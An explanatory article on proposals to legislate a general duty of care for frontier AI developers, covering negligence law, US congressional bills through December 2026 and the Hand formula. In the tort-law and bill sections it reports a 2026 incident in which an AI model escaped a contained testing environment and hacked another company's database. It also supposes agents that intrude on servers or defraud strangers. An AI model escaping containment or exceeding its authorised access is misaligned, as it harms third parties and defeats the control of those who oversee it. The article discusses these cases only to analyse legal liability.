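# Proposals to legislate a general duty of care for frontier AI developers

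## What a duty of care is and what a statute would add

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Drivers owe one to other people on the road, and doctors to their patients. Since 2023, several US legislators, scholars and think tanks have proposed legislating such a duty for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the proposals aim to prevent catastrophic harm, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a large cyberattack on public infrastructure. Senate negotiators were debating one version in September 2026 (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026).

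Developers already face lawsuits over harm from their models, mostly under ordinary negligence law. What a statute would add depends on how much that law already covers.

### The four elements of negligence

Tort law deals with civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue. Most American tort law is common law, which judges have built up state by state through decisions in individual cases. The most general tort is negligence, which makes a defendant liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff has to establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

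Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, illustrates breach with a driver. Driving at night is risky but not in itself negligent, whereas driving far above the speed limit at night, on a winding road through a residential neighbourhood, may well be. Suppose that driver hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. Drivers owe cyclists a duty of care, and the speed is good evidence of breach. Causation may be harder to prove. If the cyclist swerved out so late that a driver at the legal speed would also have hit her, her claim will probably fail. The broken leg is the damage, and without damage nobody would have a negligence claim, however reckless the driving.

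The AI example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case in a Florida federal court. A mother alleged that her son became dependent on a role-playing chatbot, which engaged him in sexual conversations, and that this led to his suicide. To prove causation, she would have had to show that the chatbot contributed to his death, which is the damage. The dispute over breach would have been about what the company should have done before release but didn't. The court considered duty on a motion to dismiss and let the negligence claim proceed in 2025. According to Fathom, the court relied on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks and so created a foreseeable danger by releasing the product. The ruling shows that a negligence claim against a chatbot company can survive a motion to dismiss, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider breach or causation.

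### Why a developer's duty to strangers is unsettled

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is the fullest treatment of this question. It finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Negligence law starts from a rule that favours plaintiffs. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care, according to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American case law.

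The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, and judges make them. The judge decides whether a duty exists, while the jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it. If the judge rules that there was no duty, the case ends before anyone examines the developer's precautions.

One source of doubt is that the harm often depends on a user's choice. Courts are wary of holding a business responsible for what its customers do with an ordinary product. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether buyers hold a valid licence, though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents. Strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm whether or not it was careful, would make the model's developer liable, but Ramakrishnan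 thinks virtually every court would refuse to go that far. It is less clear how much a developer should be liable for under negligence. Some people in the industry appear to think developers should not be liable at all. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that liability belongs with specific applications and not with the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls the no-liability position indefensible but does not try to say how far liability should extend.

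Plaintiffs have a stronger case when a model is stolen. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation that possessed anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing with it. A developer whose careless storage lets a thief steal a dangerous model and kill with it looks more like the anthrax holder than the car dealer. Legislators worry most about a case between these two, in which a paying customer gets help with a weapon from a model working as sold. No court has yet decided which of the two that case more closely resembles.

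Negligence law also protects people's money and peace of mind more narrowly than their bodies and property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court denied recovery to a lender that had relied on a carelessly prepared audit report, because the accountants had no special relationship with the lender. The lender's loss was a pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to the plaintiff's person or property. Ramakrishnan applies the rule to a careless developer whose AI agent defrauds a stranger while trying to keep a user's online business profitable. Under orthodox doctrine, the developer owes the victim nothing. Negligence law also leaves most emotional harm uncompensated if no physical injury follows, including the severe distress of a child whom a chatbot draws into sexual conversation.

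Some incidents involving frontier models could fall into this gap too. Ramakrishnan describes a malfunctioning model that repeatedly enters a company's online database, damages nothing, and leaves the company with a large bill for investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. Tort law offers that company no redress. A similar incident happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database. Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend the duty of care to cases like these. A few courts have moved in that direction, but a plaintiff cannot count on others to follow.

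Courts also disagree on whether software is a product. If it is, an injured person can use products liability, the branch of tort law for defective goods, parts of which don't require proof of negligence. If it is a service, she has to prove negligence. The *Garcia* court treated the chatbot as a product. A Missouri appeals court did the same with the Lyft ride-hailing app in 2025, as did a federal judge in California with certain social media features in 2023. A California state court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against them proceed. Even if courts agreed that software is a product, products liability applies only to harm from selling or distributing one. It would not cover harm from a model that thieves take from a company's servers, or from one the company is using internally, because neither has been put on the market.

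### What legislators can do that a court cannot

A court can recognise a common-law duty only when somebody has sued, and in negligence that means somebody has already suffered harm. A Florida ruling does not bind a court in Ohio, and a settlement sets no precedent in any state. A legislature writes a statutory duty in advance, for everyone who fits the statute's definition.

Timing is a large part of the case for a statute. Fathom points out how hard it would be for a juror to decide whether an AI company chose its tests and safeguards reasonably ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed greatly. The verdict would give companies little guidance on what to do now. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* adds that judges without deep technical expertise could shape AI development in ways nobody intended. Both are fair points about litigation, but they also apply to a badly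 drafted statute. If it requires only "reasonable care", courts will still have to decide whether a company's choices were reasonable.

First, legislators can declare that the duty exists. A single sentence could settle whether a developer must guard against misuse by its users, and the statute could also cover economic loss that the *Ultramares* rule excludes. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission abandoned in early 2025, had a broad clause of this kind. Its definition of a duty of care covered fundamental rights as well as life, physical integrity and property (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

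A statute can also define who owes the duty, by naming a class of companies and leaving out the rest. A court decides about the defendant in front of it, and other companies have to guess whether the reasoning applies to them. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have placed obligations on developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors.

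Allowing penalties without an injury is a bigger departure from tort law. The speeding driver who hits nobody owes no compensation, but can still be ticketed because speeding is itself an offence. For harms as large as those covered by frontier AI bills, the power to penalize unsafe conduct before anyone is hurt may be the most valuable thing a statute can offer. A lawsuit after a pandemic can't help the people who died, and the defendant may not have enough money to pay the damages.

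A statute can also give enforcement to an official with power to demand information, whereas in negligence the injured person has to find a lawyer and sue. Under one idea before the Senate, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could require developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. New York chose its attorney general to enforce a law on companion chatbots that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the consequences of a violation could include damages, destruction of data and shutdown of the chatbot.

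A legislature can also make a smaller change to the law of negligence, without creating a new duty. California, for example, now forbids defendants to argue, as a defence to civil liability, that the AI acted autonomously.

### A general duty and specific obligations

In traffic law, a speed limit is a specific obligation. Drivers know the limit, and police can measure their speed against it. A ban on careless driving is a general duty. It covers a driver who keeps to the limit but goes too fast for thick fog, but it also leaves drivers less certain of what they must do.

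Statutes on frontier AI have so far set specific rules rather than a general standard of care, and the rules put few substantive limits on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state, international and industry schemes, found four obligations common to all of them. The developer writes a safety framework, assesses its models' risks, adopts measures to reduce those risks, and publishes the framework, often with redactions. An official can check that a framework exists and is public without learning whether it is any good. A developer could publish a framework that omits an obvious precaution, follow it fully, and meet an obligation to publish and comply while falling short of reasonable care. It could also break the law by publishing nothing, even if it took excellent care.

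A developer can breach a general duty of care by omitting a precaution, even if every competitor omits it too. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost its cargo. The court found a breach even though most tugs had no such radio, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

The two approaches can influence each other. American courts treat customs and published standards as evidence of what is reasonable, and Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards may carry legal weight for that reason. Similarly, a developer's own safety framework could be used as evidence against it. In California's frontier law, SB 53, the legislature found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". But that is a finding, and the obligations that follow it concern frameworks and incident reports.

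Not everyone who wants stronger law wants a general duty. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition that asked Senate leaders for better specific rules, in the form of binding safety standards set by the government and not the companies. One worry about such rules is that those written today will not fit next year's models. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, uses this argument to support mandatory transparency. The argument supports a general duty about as well, because what the duty requires changes as knowledge of the risks changes, without a new statute each time.

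### Where the law stands in December 2026

Neither Congress nor any state has enacted a general duty of care for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier statutes, which AEI's October 2026 review describes as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires outside audits. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. This pattern is partly a reaction to the fight over SB 1047, after which state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). States have gone further on narrower subjects, especially chatbots and children. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier bills in Congress as of 4 December, including a discussion draft that would make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. None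 has been enacted. For harm that a frontier model does to a stranger, the general duty of care is therefore still the one that judges recognise, and its reach is uncertain.

### The choices a drafter faces

Anyone who wants to replace those doubts with a statutory duty has six decisions to make, and each one limits the next.

1. What standard of conduct must developers meet? "Reasonable care" is the familiar phrase, but a drafter can add factors for courts to weigh, or treat compliance with an approved standard as enough.
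2. Which developers and models does the duty cover? The usual tests are training compute, cost, revenue and capability. The drafter also has to decide who answers for a model after somebody else has copied or modified it.
3. Which harms count? A bill can stop at catastrophic harm, with a floor of deaths or dollars, or go on to the fraud and emotional injury that negligence law mostly leaves out.
4. Can the state act before anyone is hurt? If so, the text needs to identify the risk that justifies a fine or a court order, and the proof that officials must bring.
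5. Who enforces the duty? The candidates are a state attorney general, a federal agency, and injured people themselves through a private right of action, which is a right to sue under the statute.
6. How does the duty fit with the law already there? A savings clause would leave existing tort claims intact. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could remove some of those claims along with the three state statutes.

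## What Congress has proposed since 2023

Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed licences, compulsory testing, new rights to sue and a shield against lawsuits. None has become law, and few contain a duty of care. Two that do are the AI LEAD Act of 2025, which covers liability for harm from AI products, and a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026. Senate leaders were discussing a third version in September 2026 when their talks stalled.

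### Section 230 and the first proposals

The earliest proposals came from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. One of them dealt with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which could end a lawsuit before a court considers whether the developer was careful. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so the victim of a libel posted on a social network can sue the user who posted it but not the network. The protection does not apply if the service is itself even partly responsible for creating the information.

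Lawyers disagree about how far Section 230 protects the developer of a chatbot. The argument for immunity is that a model works from the user's prompt and text that other people wrote, much like a search engine displaying an extract from a web page. But a chatbot composes an answer that no third party wrote, instead of copying an extract. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023 that the law does not protect such output, and Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, took the same view. Theirs looks like the better reading of the statute. Section 230 also has little bearing on an AI agent that breaks into a database, because the victim's complaint is not about publishing.

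Hawley and Blumenthal's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in June 2023, sought to remove the doubt by withdrawing the immunity from any civil claim or criminal charge that involved an online service's use or provision of generative AI. That wording covered much more than chatbots. A social network might have lost its protection over a user's post because the user had polished it with the network's own AI writing tool. The bill created no new claim, so a plaintiff who got past Section 230 would still have had to prove negligence under state law, including the existence of a duty. Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

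The framework that the same two senators published in September 2023 was broader and much less precise. A new independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Both that body and injured people could sue a company whose models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that the law recognises. The framework was about a page long and did not specify whether a plaintiff would have to prove carelessness. The senators never turned the whole of it into a bill.

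In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that covered only extreme risks, meaning biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Developers would have had to notify a federal overseer before developing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and obtain a licence before releasing it. The framework had no scheme for compensating victims. The four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced a similar bill in December 2024, but it lapsed within weeks.

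### Immunity, liability and testing in 2025

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would instead limit developers' liability. It would give them immunity from civil claims, including those under state law, over errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product in serving a client. If a doctor relied on a diagnostic model that missed a tumour, the patient could still sue the doctor but generally not the developer. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation on the model, including a description of how it is meant to behave, and keep it up to date. As introduced, the bill makes exceptions for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside the professional's use of the product.

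The bill therefore offers developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. A developer that openly documented a weakness could keep its immunity even if it had carelessly failed to fix it. This makes some sense when a trained professional stands between the model and the client, since the professional can read the documentation and check the output. That reasoning doesn't apply when a model harms a stranger with no professional involved, and the bill doesn't cover such cases.

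Three months later Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill that comes closest to putting negligence law into a federal statute. It would create a federal right to sue the developer of an AI system on any of four grounds.

- **Careless design.** The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system, and this failure was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold the developer responsible.
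- **Inadequate warnings.** The developer failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings, with the same requirement of causation.
- **Broken promises.** The system did not live up to an express warranty, which includes any material statement of fact or promise about it, and harm followed.
- **A defective product.** The system was in an unreasonably dangerous condition at the time of sale or distribution. Here liability is strict, so the developer pays even if it "exercised all possible care".

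The two grounds that depend on whether the developer took reasonable care impose a duty of care in the ordinary sense. Suppose a user persuades a commercial model to plan an attack on a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for careless design. The hospital would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design, perhaps a better filter on requests, could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The bill waives the need to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from circumstantial evidence, which would help a plaintiff who can't say what went wrong inside the model.

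A failure-to-warn claim would help the hospital less, because the attacker would have been the one reading the warnings. Such a claim better suits a user harmed by ordinary use of a product, who must still prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time. The developer need not warn of an obvious danger, but the bill presumes that dangers are not obvious to anyone under 18. A warranty claim might help the hospital more if the developer had advertised that its model refused to help with cyberattacks.

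The bill departs most from a duty of care in its strict-liability clause. A plaintiff who claims careless design must prove an alternative design, but the strict-liability clause has no such requirement and does not define a defective condition. A plaintiff with no alternative design could therefore rely on that clause. The developer would reply that a court cannot call a design defective without comparing it with a better one, and judges would have to decide who was right. The clause does settle one question that is difficult under the common law, because it covers products that are dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A developer could not escape liability merely by showing that its customer had misused the product, although it could still argue that the customer's crime broke the chain of causation.

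The bill covers far more than frontier developers. Its definition of an AI system includes almost any software that makes or assists predictions, recommendations or decisions, with no threshold for computing power, cost or revenue. A two-person company selling a scheduling program would owe the same duty as OpenAI. The definition of harm includes financial loss and some emotional distress, so the bill would cover losses that victims must bear themselves under the *Ultramares* rule. Companies that use or resell a system would be liable as developers if they substantially modified it or deliberately misused it, and would be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

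Under the AI LEAD Act, individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, and developers could not use contracts or terms of service to waive their liability. But a developer would breach the central provisions only once a claimant had suffered harm, so even the US Attorney General would normally have to wait until then to sue. In their summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley stress that it prescribes no particular steps and leaves companies to decide how to make their products safe. They list among its endorsers the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, the youth-led advocacy group Encode AI and several parents' organisations.

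The AI LEAD Act, which has not become law, has two gaps that matter to anyone borrowing from its text. Its test for careless design applies at the time of sale or distribution, which fits badly with a model that causes harm while its developer is still using it internally. The bill also does not change Section 230, whose immunity can defeat both federal and state civil claims, so a developer could still raise it against a claim based on what a chatbot wrote.

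Hawley also joined Blumenthal in September 2025 to introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has no comparable right to sue. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, and a company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer that took part could still release a model that did badly in the tests, though Congress would then know about the results. This bill has not passed either. A year after its introduction, the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

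### Senator Blackburn's draft

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the nearly 300-page Trump America AI Act on 18 March 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. According to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the draft would place a duty of care on companies that develop or deploy AI, requiring them to "prevent foreseeable harm", and would expose them to liability. The firm sees this as a move towards treating AI regulation as a products liability matter.

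A Republican senator has put a duty of care into a draft bill named after a president who has resisted new rules for AI companies. Its scope is closer to that of the AI LEAD Act than to that of a frontier bill, since it covers deployers as well as developers. The phrase "prevent foreseeable harm" would need careful interpretation, because taken literally it would put a developer in breach whenever a foreseeable harm occurred, even if the developer had done everything reasonable to avoid it. A duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm would demand much less. The difference could decide a large share of cases, since developers can foresee in a general way that criminals will misuse a capable model.

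The business news outlet PYMNTS reported that the draft would also end Section 230. This fits with the duty of care, because chatbot companies would lose a possible defence against claims that they had breached it. But the change would also affect every website that hosts users' posts, bringing a large, separate dispute into the debate over AI safety. The draft's treatment of state law is a similar problem. Barnes & Thornburg point out that it overrides some state AI rules but lets states pass stronger protections and preserves much of their general law. The draft is not among the three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December.

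### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The main bipartisan effort in the House in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a 269-page discussion draft in early June. It would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, these rules would apply the leading state laws nationwide, and companies that failed to comply would face civil penalties and court orders. The commerce secretary could also set minimum quality standards.

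The draft drew immediate opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have suspended some state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, although Trahan and two other Democrats supported it.

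Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill. They went from the draft to a formal bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Obernolte introduced the bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July with five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a tiered system with heavier obligations for larger developers.

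The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two main tiers. A "large" frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill provides for licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. A verification organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer did not carry out.

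The adequacy test is the closest the July text's assessment scheme comes to a standard of care. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. Negligence law also weighs costs against benefits, but it compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm the safeguard would prevent. The FRONTIER test compares the benefits and risk of the whole model, so it tolerates more avoidable risk from more useful models. Suppose a model promises benefits worth $100 billion and carries a catastrophic risk with an expected cost of $10 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that risk. The model passes the FRONTIER test without the safeguard. Under negligence law, a court would compare the $50 million with the $5 billion of expected harm that the safeguard avoids, and would probably find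 the developer careless for leaving it out.

Trahan later revised the bill, and her revision was the version that mattered in Congress in December. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the June draft, it would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan has said that they are still talking. Anthropic circulated its own draft in the autumn. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that draft much weaker than the Obernolte–Trahan text.

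### The Senate talks on a duty of care

The phrase "duty of care" reached the Senate leadership in September 2026. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Cruz, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed over how far to go.

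The details come from *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist familiar with the talks. The commerce secretary could request proof of reasonable steps and send government auditors to test a developer's products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block the release of a model it thought unsafe. Companies could challenge such a decision in court. The package would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

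The request for proof would reverse the usual arrangement of a negligence case, because the developer would have to show an official, before any injury, that it was being careful. This would help considerably when most of the evidence about a model is on the developer's own computers. But Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and the account contains no mention of a right for injured people to sue. If only the commerce secretary can invoke the duty, it will have little effect unless the secretary chooses to ask for proof.

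President Trump also seemed unlikely to sign new rules, since he said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate for regulating and prosecuting technology companies. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said that the negotiators did not yet have a bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. The proposed duty of care is therefore known only from news reports, which makes it a poor model for anyone drafting a statute, even though it involved more powerful politicians than the other proposals did.

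### Proposals from October to December 2026

Democrats proposed two separate plans on 7 October. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released what Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* calls a comprehensive framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. Law360's summary does not mention a duty of care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) identifies Trahan as the sponsor of the other plan, a House draft on lawsuits against developers.

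Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, would clarify developers' liability when their AI agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. A third party here is anyone other than the developer and its customer, such as a business whose website a customer's agent damages. Third parties have the most uncertain position under the common law. Legislators could make their suits easier, for instance, by declaring that a duty exists, by making the developer prove that it was careful, or by removing the need to prove carelessness at all. Only the first two would keep reasonable care as the standard. Trahan has kept liability separate from the FRONTIER Act, so Congress could pass a system of evaluations without agreeing on liability.

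The SAFE AI Act combines the two. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It was the only bipartisan text among the main frontier bills in December. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November. Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The full discussion draft followed at the start of December, and Beyer's release, carried by Targeted News Service, is dated 2 December.

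Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three main frontier bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, could limit how fast a company's models gained in capability and require human oversight of the work. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

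The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this rule depends on what the model did, not on how careful the developer was, which would make it strict liability rather than a duty of care. If a shop owner asked an agent to fix a website and it broke into another company's server to do so, negligence law would require that company to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer had omitted. Under strict liability, the company would need to prove only the intrusion and its losses. But the word "unintended" might exclude the misuse that worries legislators most, such as a terrorist getting a model's help with a weapon, because the user intended the result. Unless the rule looks to the developer's intention instead, victims of such misuse might have only ordinary negligence law to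 rely on.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. Advance approval can stop a careless release, which a lawsuit can't. But it gives the developer an incentive to satisfy the examiner, and a separate duty of care would be needed to keep the developer looking for dangers the examiner missed.

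Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Durbin, the lead sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, is retiring from the Senate. But Democrats will control the new Congress, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 4 December 2026) reported that the party was turning its attention to AI's most serious risks. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in January, with or without changes.

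### Which texts contain a duty of care

The table sorts the proposals by their main legal mechanism. It leaves out Cantwell's framework, which is an outline of aims.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Legal mechanism | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty of care** | | | |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Durbin, Hawley | Reasonable care in design and warnings, alongside warranty and strict liability | Introduced, not passed |
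| Trump America AI Act (2026) | Blackburn | Duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiations (2026) | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Proof of reasonable steps at the commerce secretary's request | Stalled in September |
| **Other rules on liability** | | | |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (2023) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Removes a defence, creates no new claim | Lapsed |
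| Bipartisan framework (2023) | Blumenthal, Hawley | Licensing and a right to sue, with no stated standard of care | Never a complete bill |
| RISE Act (2025) | Lummis | Immunity in exchange for disclosure | Introduced, not passed |
| CLAIM Act (2026) | Trahan | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Liability for models' unintended actions, alongside testing and safety standards | Discussion draft |
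| **Mainly disclosure, testing or approval** | | | |
| Framework on extreme risks (2024) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Notification and licensing | Later bill lapsed |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Compulsory participation in federal testing | Introduced, not passed |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Obernolte, Trahan | Published plans, incident reports and audits | Frontier part became the FRONTIER Act |
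| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Obernolte, Trahan; Trahan alone leads the revision | Published frameworks, audits and independent assessment | Revised, not passed |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Schiff | Approval before release | Announced 3 December |

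## Setting the standard of conduct

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, writing for the group that promoted California's bill, explained "reasonable care" as what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, which is the ordinary negligence test. Applied to a frontier developer, the test compares its conduct with that of a competent company training a similarly powerful model, given what such a company knew at the time.

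In a lawsuit, the plaintiff usually names a precaution that the company left out, perhaps a filter on questions about pathogens or another month of testing, and argues that a reasonable developer would have taken it. The company may reply that the precaution would have cost too much, would not have worked, or would have made the model less useful to honest users. The jury doesn't have to decide whether the company was careful in general. An agency enforcing a statutory duty would hear much the same arguments, possibly before the model was released.

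### The Hand formula

The best-known way to settle such an argument comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944, six barges broke away from a New York pier after a tug's crew had adjusted their lines. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

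The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, made the owner's duty depend on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

The law requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P must represent how much the precaution would reduce the probability of harm.

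Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points, from 1% to 0.4%. If the catastrophe would do $5 billion of harm, the safeguard averts an expected $30 million a year, and the law does not require it. If the harm would be $10 billion, the safeguard averts an expected $60 million a year, and the law requires it. The safeguard becomes mandatory when the harm would exceed about $6.7 billion.

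Whether the developer would have to buy the safeguard also depends on the probabilities. In the table, the safeguard always removes 60% of the risk, and only the starting estimate of that risk varies. Bold figures exceed the safeguard's $40 million cost, so the developer would have to buy it in those cases.

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Yearly chance with it | Expected harm averted, $5 billion loss | Expected harm averted, $10 billion loss |
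|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | $15 million | $30 million |
| 1% | 0.4% | $30 million | **$60 million** |
| 2% | 0.8% | **$60 million** | **$120 million** |

Halving the starting estimate can clear the developer of negligence in the $10 billion case, and doubling it can make the developer negligent in the $5 billion case. Nobody can measure the chance of a model-assisted epidemic to within a factor of two. Harbour masters had seen many barges come loose, whereas estimates for frontier models rest on capability tests and expert judgement about events that have not happened. Each side in a lawsuit could probably find a respectable expert to support the estimate it needs.

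The formula is more useful for cheap precautions. If the same safeguard cost $1 million, it would be worth buying to prevent any harm above about $167 million, and disputes over the exact probability would rarely matter. The formula is harder to apply to expensive measures, such as delaying a release by six months or keeping a model off the market.

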